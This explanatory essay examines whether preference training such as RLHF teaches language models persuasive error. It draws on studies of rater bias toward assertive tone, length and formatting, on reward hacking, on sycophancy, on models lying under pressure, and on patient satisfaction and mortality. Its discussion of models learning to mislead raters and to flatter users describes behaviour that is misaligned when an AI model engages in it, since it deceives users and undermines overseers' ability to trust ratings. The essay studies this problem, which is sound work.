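# When Raters Reward Manner over Accuracy: Whether Language Models Learn Persuasive Error

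## How ratings of answers become training

Preference training adjusts a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that its answers score well with raters. Raters are people who score or compare answers, though developers often use a second model to imitate them. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. Developers rely on ratings because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most questions. But a rating reflects everything a rater notices, including things unrelated to whether the answer is true. Researchers disagree about whether training on such ratings teaches models to give convincing wrong answers.

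A medical question from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kilograms has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning that his blood is dangerously acidic. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? A common formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of how much acid-neutralising capacity his blood lacks, here 40) by his weight and by 0.3, giving 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq in that period, because correcting the acidity too fast carries its own risks.

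Suppose a rater with three minutes and no medical training must choose between two invented answers. The first is a single sentence recommending about 150 mEq over the first four hours, then reassessment. The second opens with a sympathetic line, lists the patient's weight and blood values under a bold heading, works through the formula step by step, and confidently concludes that he needs 780 mEq in four hours. The rater might choose the second because its arithmetic is correct and its presentation is thorough, even though its dose is about five times the recommended one.

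The answers differ in manner (tone, confidence, length, formatting, warmth and fluency) and in accuracy (whether the claims and advice are correct). A persuasive error is a wrong answer that raters accept as right because of its manner. The 780 mEq answer is one if the rater accepts it for that reason.

### Neighbouring faults

Most wrong answers are plain errors. When a model gives the wrong dose in a clumsy sentence, for example, the rater marks it down, as intended. Raters also accept some wrong answers for reasons unrelated to manner, such as not knowing the subject. The usual measure, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. It doesn't separate raters who were persuaded from raters who didn't know the subject, so a high rate is weak evidence of persuasion. A rise in the rate after training is stronger evidence, though it could also happen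 because the model's mistakes became subtler.

On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false, intending someone else to believe it. A sincere falsehood is therefore not a lie, and a lie need not convince anyone. An answer is a persuasive error if it is false and the rater accepts it, even if the model believes and intends nothing.

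*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applied the philosophers' distinction to language models. It took a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief, then put the model under pressure to state something else, and counted a lie whenever the statement and the belief differed. A false belief reported honestly counted only as inaccuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Persuasive error can involve either fault. A model's belief about the bicarbonate dose may be wrong, or the belief may be right and the model may still write the wrong dose because answers of that sort have earned reward.

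Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, depends on the user having a view to agree with. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular definition, a tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a model agreeing with a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and treats lavish praise of the user as a separate behaviour. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) extends the term to affirmation that compromises independent judgement even where no fact is wrong, but excludes mere warmth or politeness. The bicarbonate question contains no opinion to agree with, so the 780 mEq answer is not sycophantic agreement, but it could still persuade the rater. Sycophancy and persuasive error overlap when the rater is also the user and already holds the false belief.

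### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic recipe into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Next, they collect raters' preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what raters will prefer. Then they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

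OpenAI's InstructGPT established the approach, and ChatGPT inherited its methods. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's own. The rankings covered 33,000 prompts and were used to train a reward model. The last stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model rated the answers.

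Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert points out that raters often choose an answer that is better than the alternative but still not correct. Models have since taken over much of this work because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, and a model's less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while model ratings are consistent but biased. If human raters systematically favour manner over accuracy, their ratings are more biased than this rule suggests.

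To turn choices into scores, the reward model gives each answer a number r, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two numbers into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. If the scores differ by one point, it predicts that 73 per cent of choices will go to the higher-scoring answer, and if they differ by two points, 88 per cent. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. The developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the average loss as small as possible.

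If 70 of 100 raters prefer the 780 mEq answer to the correct one, the best fit scores it about 0.85 higher. Accuracy affects this gap only to the extent that it influenced the raters. The reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, and it does so using whatever features were associated with the answers raters chose. Gunjal and colleagues list response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the superficial features that such models tend to overfit.

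In the final step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers do not let it chase the score without limit. The quantity they maximise is

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from where they began. A large β holds the model close to its starting point; a small β leaves it freer to pursue reward.

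The choice of β has a large effect on how strongly the trained model favours the answer raters preferred. At the exact optimum of this expression, the odds of one answer against another are their starting odds multiplied by e^(score gap / β). Suppose the two bicarbonate answers start out equally likely, with the score gap of 0.85. At β = 1, the trained model picks the 780 mEq answer over the other 70 per cent of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. At β = 0.25, it does so 97 per cent of the time. Real training only approximates the optimum, but the arithmetic shows how a moderate preference among raters can become a nearly fixed habit in a model.

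None of this makes preference training a mistake. Developers now combine it with other methods over many rounds, and Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style, so it is partly meant to change a model's manner. The problem arises when raters reward manner where they should have rewarded accuracy. Training on ratings may also make a model more accurate. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as its predecessor, GPT-3, on TruthfulQA, a test built around plausible-sounding falsehoods. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should stay within a supplied text, it made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT was trained on contractors' sample answers as well as their rankings, so these results cannot show how much of the gain came from preferences.

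### Correctness, verdict and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) labels three quantities R\*, R-human and R-train. Keeping them separate makes the argument over persuasive error easier to follow.

R\* is true correctness, which is what developers want. Establishing it usually takes experts, often several, working without a time limit, and this is too expensive to do at scale. R-human is the rater's verdict. It comes from individuals under time pressure, who take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors and sometimes approve flawed answers that are assertive or long. R-train is the reward used in training. It is an automatic substitute for the rater's verdict, needed because training requires far more scores than people could supply. A reward model fitted to raters' choices learns their errors as well as their good judgment. For the 780 mEq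 answer, R\* is zero, but the hurried rater's verdict may be favourable and the reward high.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it was meant to measure falls. Much of it is obvious to human readers. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model that exploited ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap, by writing summaries that people could barely read. Human evaluation catches this kind of failure because people rate the summaries lower even as the reward rises. With persuasive error, the reward and the human ratings both rise while correctness does not, so human evaluation has the same flaw as the reward it was meant to check.

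Wen and colleagues also give a reason to expect the dangerous case to be rarer. Training exposes the model to R-train and never directly to R-human. A trick that raises the reward misleads people only if it also works on them, and many tricks will work only on the reward model. Ordinary training would therefore produce persuasive error only if the reward model and the raters share weaknesses. That is plausible because the reward model learned from human ratings, but it has to be shown by experiment.

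### Scoring by rubric

For some tasks, developers don't need a rater. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run tests on code, and the result serves as the reward. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No such program exists for the kind of answer a doctor would want to the bicarbonate question, because a sound recommendation can be worded in many ways, with good or bad reasons and with or without the necessary warnings. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) write that developers began using rubrics in training because open-ended tasks lack this kind of automatic check.

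A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, against which someone scores an answer; the idea comes from educational measurement. Among its forerunners in training, Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, count Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against general written principles. Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, wrote a separate rubric for each question and used the score itself as the reward. A judge model, meaning a language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion, returns a yes or a no for every item. Then

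reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The division makes scores comparable between long and short rubrics. The result is the answer's coverage, which is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets.

The published rubric for the bicarbonate question has seven criteria, but two are enough for a sample calculation. Recommending about 150 mEq over the first four hours earns 5 points, and accurately using the patient's weight and blood values in the explanation earns 3. The one-sentence answer meets only the first criterion and scores 5/8, or 0.625. The polished answer meets only the second and scores 3/8, or 0.375. An answer that met both would score 1.

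This rubric ranks the two answers correctly, but only narrowly, and because of the criteria chosen. Applying the formula correctly is another item on the same list, also with a weight of 5. If that item were paired with the dose, the two answers would tie at 0.5. A plain sum cannot make the dose decisive. That would require a gate, a criterion that cancels credit earned elsewhere when an answer fails it. All the items used here are presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, so adding false statements doesn't lower its score. Precision, the share of an answer's statements that are correct, is a separate measurement.

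Little changes except the source of the reward. Shan and Shao put the rubric score into the same expression as before, with the same penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gunjal and colleagues had larger models write the rubrics from reference answers, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then produced 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

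The best variant gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall mark, without the explicit sum. Compared with training on a judge's mark given without a rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench is also scored by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence about accuracy, because each question has a known answer.

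How closely a rubric reward tracks the truth depends on where its criteria come from. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, models trained with rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers scored 35.9 per cent, about the same as the 34.8 per cent for models trained with physicians' rubrics. When the language model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0 per cent, still well above the 23.9 per cent from marks given without a rubric. A fixed checklist for all prompts, with items such as "response contains correct information", also did worse than rubrics written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the requirements and common mistakes that a general list leaves out. Such an item also leaves the judge model to work out the correct information, such as the right dose of bicarbonate, without help.

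## How manner changes raters' judgement of accuracy

Preference training can pass on a bias toward manner only if raters already have that bias. One way to test for it is to change the tone of a model's answers, keep the task the same, and count the errors that raters miss. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using five language models that wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They instructed the models to answer either cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar, or assertively, as if they knew it very well. Crowdworkers who couldn't see the instruction marked each answer for factual errors. The researchers then checked about 300 answers themselves to estimate how many contained errors.

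| Tone requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers flagged errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate in ordinary answers, more than half in cautious answers, and less than a tenth in assertive ones. The assertive answers looked the most accurate to the crowdworkers, even though the researchers found the most errors in them. The crowdworkers had the means to check, since their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

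The researchers' figures are rough. They checked only about 60 answers for each style, so the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent could easily be chance, and they concede that they were not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But none of these problems could plausibly explain the wide gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent.

Difficult vocabulary had much less effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1 per cent of answers when the hidden instruction asked for short, simple words, and in 4.4 per cent when it asked for technical language. The researchers found errors in 25.0 and 18.6 per cent, respectively.

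A language model's confident tone is a poor signal of accuracy for raters, because the tone is only loosely connected to the model's knowledge. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had a model judge political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already assessed. They compared how assertive its explanations sounded with its internal certainty, an estimate of the probability behind each verdict. The two were only weakly related, and the explanations stayed assertive even when the certainty was low.

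### What a single score leaves out

In most preference data, raters give one overall verdict and do not judge factual errors separately, so accuracy is only one of the things that affect the verdict. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in answers, and another group score answers from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the supplied text also lowered it, but by much less. Four kinds of error, all rare, had no measurable effect.

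This estimate covers only the errors that crowdworkers noticed. They missed most of the factual errors, and an error that nobody notices can hardly affect an overall score. Giving accuracy too little weight and failing to detect errors are separate weaknesses, and both favour answers like the polished 780 mEq one.

Overall scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and with complexity (0.53). These correlations don't show that tone caused the higher scores, since a better answer may also sound more assured. Longer answers also scored higher, up to the point where they began to repeat themselves. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters scored answers containing false statements higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The correct one-sentence answer to the bicarbonate question would be at a disadvantage with such raters.

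Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because their general impression of an answer affects how accurate they judge it to be. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written to a different question. The swap made the answer irrelevant but no less factual. Raters correctly marked it down for relevance, but they also rated it less factual and more self-contradictory, apparently because they had already judged it to be bad overall.

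### When the wrong answer agrees with the user

A model can make a wrong answer convincing through argument as well as tone. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that humans use only ten per cent of their brains. For each one, they had a model write answers that agreed with a user who held the misconception, and selected the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. They compared this answer with two truthful ones, one that only corrected the user and one that also explained why the user was wrong.

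The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A bare correction gives the user very little information, so its low score may reflect its lack of detail more than its accuracy. Sycophantic answers usually scored lower than corrections that included an explanation. But they still scored higher 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which were those that Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true.

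People showed a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues gave each pair of answers to five crowdworkers, who could not check them online or by other means. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the false beliefs, so the answers weren't flattering them. When they chose the wrong answer, its argument had presumably persuaded them.

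The same researchers also analysed ordinary preference data, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and authority. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters had chosen, and in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was an even better predictor. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

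Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether raters reward agreement even when the user is wrong. They had a language model grade how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. They then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The table gives this gap in percentage points for HH-RLHF and two other datasets.

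| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Raters in HH-RLHF rewarded agreement with valid factual claims far more than agreement with invalid moral ones, which is what a developer would want. Chatbot Arena showed the reverse pattern. Voters there are the users themselves, so they may be defending their own side of a quarrel. The Community Alignment raters, recruited across five countries for a study of diverse values, slightly preferred answers that resisted invalid moral claims.

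These results weaken the idea that people generally reward flattery, but they don't rule out harm from training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model that sees many valid claims may learn to reward agreement, and then reward it even when the claims are invalid.

When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased, but two of the three increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. In a harder test, they used the reward model to choose among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the most difficult misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. A judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25 per cent, so the reward model often chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

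### Length and formatting

Chatbot Arena is also the best-known source of evidence on length and layout. Visitors to the site ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, the same one that developers use to fit reward models, except that each model gets a single strength, s, in place of a score for every answer. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds a term to the formula:

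P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + γ × d))

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. LMSYS used four such terms, for length and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The votes can determine γ because the same two models are compared many times, sometimes with answers of similar length and sometimes not, and the formula uses the difference in how people vote between these cases.

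Suppose two models are equally strong, but one writes longer answers, and γ × d comes to 0.4 in its favour. That model will win 60 per cent of the votes. Without the style term, those wins would count as strength and the wordier model would rank higher, but with the term included the two models tie.

In LMSYS's original ranking, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, placed surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models placed lower than many users thought they deserved. After LMSYS adjusted for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's largest Llama model rose. Length had a much larger effect than any of the formatting features. Other rankings have since included similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a public-vote ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

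Length also affects model judges' ratings. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fitted a formula to predict which answer a judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Since the human votes were not corrected for length, length had probably affected the judge's choices more than it affects people's.

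Style control can also overcorrect, because a longer answer often contains more information, which voters may be rewarding. Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length influenced model judges through the amount of information in an answer. Arena, as the site is now called, raises a similar concern about its later adjustment for emotional tone, since positive answers may also be better. The analysis is observational, as nobody gave voters the same content in two formats.

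Style also explains only part of users' preferences. In a draft paper on the Arena, Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimated that improvements in intelligence accounted for 61 per cent of the average user's gain from improved models, and 71 per cent for coding.

The main limitation of Arena votes as evidence about persuasive error is that voters say which answer they prefer, not which they believe. Someone can like a tidy list without trusting it more than a paragraph. Style control shows that presentation wins votes, but Hosking's experiment is much better evidence that presentation makes raters miss mistakes.

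### Lay readers and medical answers

Most people can't tell whether a medical answer is right, but they may act on it anyway. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians assessed the AI answers and classed 56 per cent as highly accurate and 44 per cent as less accurate. Then 96 lay participants read a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them. The figures are average ratings from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

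| Lay readers' judgement | More accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Readers rated the more accurate AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness, and rated the less accurate ones about the same as the doctors'. Their willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between the three sets of answers.

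Length can't explain this, as all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. They also didn't differ significantly in emotional tone or on a standard readability formula. But participants said they understood the AI answers better. Some of the doctors' replies seem hastily typed. One, to an American football player who wanted to tape his fingers, has several spelling mistakes and an unclosed bracket. Clearer writing may have made the AI answers more believable, although Shekar and colleagues didn't test the effect of clarity separately.

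The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. An AI answer went into the less accurate group if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so many answers in that group may have been doubtful rather than wrong. The 87 per cent is therefore not a false positive rate. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a follow-up, three of them also rated the doctors' answers, and they rated the AI answers significantly less accurate. Six other physicians, who did not know the source of either set, saw no significant difference. Knowing the source may therefore have influenced the accuracy ratings that the paper used as its standard.

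So the study suggests that lay readers barely distinguish between answers that physicians trust and answers that physicians doubt, since only eight percentage points separate the two. It is only weak evidence that they wrongly prefer a machine to a doctor. Even the first finding comes from people who imagined themselves as patients and read answers from a model that is now several generations old.

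### How much of a rating is a judgement

All these studies assume that a rating expresses some view of the answer, even if a mistaken one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that ratings often may not express any view. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Psychologists have also found that people form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

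To look for the same behaviour in preference data, they searched the PRISM dataset for cases where one rater had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 19.9 per cent of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of pairs, which suggests that a minority of steadier raters, with many pairs each, lowered the overall figure. One person rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

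Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 inconsistent cases in which the exchange was exactly the same according to likely cause. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion and 14 a preference formed on the spot. They relied on their own reading of the content and did not ask the raters what they had been thinking. The sorting also covers only cases already known to be inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that most ratings reflect no real opinion. The researchers accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

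Random ratings tend to cancel each other out, which can let a biased minority decide the result. Suppose that 100 raters compare the two answers to the bicarbonate question. Sixty don't know which is right and pick at random, and the other 40 choose the wrong answer, 780 mEq, because it looks more thorough. That answer gets about 30 votes from the first group and 40 from the second, or 70 per cent in all. Collecting ten times as many ratings would give the same 70 per cent with greater certainty. If the 60 had recognised the right dose, the wrong answer would have lost by 60 to 40.

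Inconsistent ratings do not always cancel each other out. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, and the less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings on average. When the researchers removed these raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could also push many raters' choices in the same direction, though they have not yet tested the idea.

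Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms measures how consistently people judge facts, and a question with a right answer may produce more consistent ratings than one about role models. But a rater who can't tell whether a dose is correct still has to choose, much like a survey respondent without an opinion. Such a rater can still see each answer's tone, length and layout.

### What raters catch

Raters are good at spotting failures that are obvious from reading the answer. In Hosking and colleagues' attention checks, they scored the off-topic answer below the other one more than 97 per cent of the time. They also agreed closely on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less closely on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). Unlike an irrelevant answer, a false date or dose looks the same as a true one until someone checks it.

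Subject knowledge would help raters catch such errors, but it may not be the main thing they lack. Hosking and his co-authors are computer scientists, not experts on product descriptions or household tasks, and the crowdworkers could use the same search engines. The researchers probably found more errors because they took more care, but none of the experiments described here tested this by giving the same raters more time. Wen and colleagues also used time limits, to imitate ordinary rating conditions.

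Raters' attention is easier to direct. Some of Hosking's crowdworkers went through a list of possible errors before giving an overall score, and their scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error than the scores of people who had never seen the list. But they could only take account of the errors they found, and they found very few when an answer sounded confident.

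## Whether satisfied patients have better clinical outcomes

Patients have rated their doctors for much longer than anyone has rated chatbots, and researchers can compare those ratings with what later happened to the patients. Most research suggests that more satisfied patients have better outcomes. A 2012 American study that drew national attention found instead that the most satisfied patients were the most likely to die. If this held generally, people would be rewarding care that shortens their lives, but later analyses have disputed the finding.

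### The 2012 mortality study

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which interviews a representative sample of Americans over two years. The study included 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor at least once in the past year, and measured their satisfaction in the first year and their hospital use and spending in the second. It also tracked deaths among 36,428 of these adults using records to the end of 2006, and 1,396 of them died over an average follow-up of 3.9 years.

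The satisfaction score came from five questions. In four, patients reported how often doctors and other clinicians had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect for what the patient had to say, and spent enough time. In the fifth, they rated all their health care out of 10. The researchers averaged the five answers with equal weight and divided the patients into quarters by score. The score largely measures manner, because four of the questions were about how clinicians communicated and none was about whether a diagnosis was right.

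Compared with the least satisfied quarter of patients, the most satisfied quarter had 12 per cent higher odds of a hospital admission in the second year. Their treatment cost 8.8 per cent more, and their prescription drugs 9.1 per cent more. They made slightly fewer emergency visits, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

At any given time, the most satisfied patients were dying at a rate 26 per cent higher than the least satisfied (hazard ratio 1.26). This figure accounts for differences in age, income, insurance, smoking, reported health and previous use of care. If 38 in every 1,000 of the least satisfied patients died during the study, about 48 would die in an otherwise similar group of the most satisfied. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.05 to 1.53, so the data are consistent with an increase as small as 5 per cent or as large as 53 per cent.

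Mortality did not rise steadily with satisfaction. The second and third satisfaction quartiles had hazard ratios of 1.08 and 1.02, and neither differed significantly from 1. A steady rise would have been stronger evidence that care that pleases patients does harm, although the harm might begin only at the highest levels of satisfaction.

Fenton and his co-authors suspected that unnecessary treatment explained the result. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that will do them little good, doctors often agree, and every treatment carries some risk. They also considered whether satisfaction might be a sign of illness, since people who depend heavily on their doctors may rate them more highly. They doubted this because the most satisfied patients reported better physical and mental health than the others, and because the hazard ratio rose to 1.44 when they excluded patients with poor self-rated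 health and three or more chronic diseases. They still urged caution in interpreting the results and did not want hospitals to disregard satisfaction.

### Confounding by illness

Severe illness could confound the relationship between satisfaction and death by influencing both. Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, point out that severely ill patients receive extra attention, which may lead them to rate their doctors more favourably than healthier patients do. They are also more likely to die. Satisfaction and death would then rise together even if a doctor's manner had no effect on survival. Adjusting for illness removes this confounding only if the survey measures illness well, and a count of eight diagnoses does not distinguish a mild case from an advanced one.

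Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed the same survey in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. They separated deaths that medical care might have prevented, which they call amenable, from deaths it could not have prevented, such as those from end-stage pancreatic cancer. Satisfaction was significantly associated with the deaths that care could not have prevented, but not with the amenable ones. This pattern fits hidden illness better than quality of care as an explanation for the deaths.

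The numbers are less decisive than this summary suggests. *Can patients be satisfied to death?* (Hays, 2015), a slide presentation by one of Xu's co-authors, gives nearly equal hazard ratios for the most satisfied quarter, 1.26 for deaths that care could not have prevented and 1.23 for amenable deaths. Only 21 per cent of the 1,287 deaths were amenable, which leaves about 270, too few to establish an effect of that size. The reasoning also has a gap, because excessive treatment might still have hastened a death that good care could not have prevented.

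Xu and colleagues also found that more than half of the respondents had moved to a different quarter of the rating scale a year later. Patients in the top quarter both times had a hazard ratio of only 1.09 compared with those in the bottom quarter both times, which was not significant. If care that pleases patients caused the harm, two years of it should have caused more harm than one year.

When the reanalysis tested the five questions separately, only the one about time was significantly associated with death (1.17). The question about listening carefully showed no association (0.98). Since sicker patients need longer appointments, hidden illness would be most likely to affect answers about time. But five independent tests at the usual threshold have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive, so this result deserves little weight.

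### What adjusting for illness did

In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, the original group (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) used the same five questions with a larger sample of 92,952 people surveyed between 2000 and 2015. They counted only the 907 deaths that occurred during each person's two years of participation, which partly addresses the objection that ratings change over time. They adjusted in three stages for differences between patients. The table gives the odds of death for each quarter of patients, grouped by satisfaction, relative to the least satisfied quarter.

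| Adjusted for | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, income and other social factors | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus patients' reports of their own health | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| The same, plus smoking, number of diseases and use of care | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.59 |

When Jerant and colleagues adjusted only for social factors, satisfaction had no association with death. The association appeared when they also adjusted for health, and further adjustment didn't reduce it. If satisfied patients died more often because they were sicker, adjusting for illness should have reduced the difference. The researchers concluded that too little adjustment for illness could not explain their earlier finding.

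The change arises because satisfied patients reported better health than the others but did not die less often, so they died more often than their reported health would predict. Whether this reveals a hidden harm depends on whether satisfied and dissatisfied patients mean the same thing by "very good" health.

Adjusting for self-rated health may not make satisfied and dissatisfied patients comparable, because some people give generous answers to every question. In an invented example, there are 10,000 generous raters and 10,000 harsh ones. In each group, 8,000 people are well, of whom 1 per cent die, and 2,000 are ill, of whom 5 per cent die, so each group has 180 deaths. But 500 of the ill generous raters describe their health as good, and 500 of the well harsh raters describe theirs as poor.

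| | Deaths among those reporting good health | Deaths among those reporting poor health | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous raters | 105 of 8,500 (1.24%) | 75 of 1,500 (5.0%) | 180 of 10,000 |
| Harsh raters | 75 of 7,500 (1.00%) | 105 of 2,500 (4.2%) | 180 of 10,000 |

The generous raters die 24 per cent more often among people who report good health and 19 per cent more often among people who report poor health. An analysis that adjusted for reported health would therefore find that satisfied patients die at a higher rate, even though satisfaction has no effect on anyone and the two groups have the same number of deaths overall. Leaving out everyone who reports poor health wouldn't help, because the generous raters who are ill but report good health would stay in.

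Some of Fenton and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. The most satisfied patients were on average six years older than the least satisfied and had about as many chronic diseases and slightly more prescriptions. Yet 28 per cent of them called their health excellent, compared with 16 per cent of the least satisfied.

The third stage of adjustment in the 2019 study is evidence against the hidden-illness explanation, because it included diagnoses and hospital stays, which depend less on a person's outlook and should have revealed some of that illness. But these measures may be too crude to do so. In the same stage, the number of chronic diseases had no significant association with death (0.95 for each additional disease), presumably because the other health measures had already accounted for it. This doesn't show that chronic disease is harmless, and the figure for satisfaction needs equally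 careful interpretation. Hays objected that the 2012 study made a good experience look more dangerous than a major chronic illness, but that comparison means little for the same reason.

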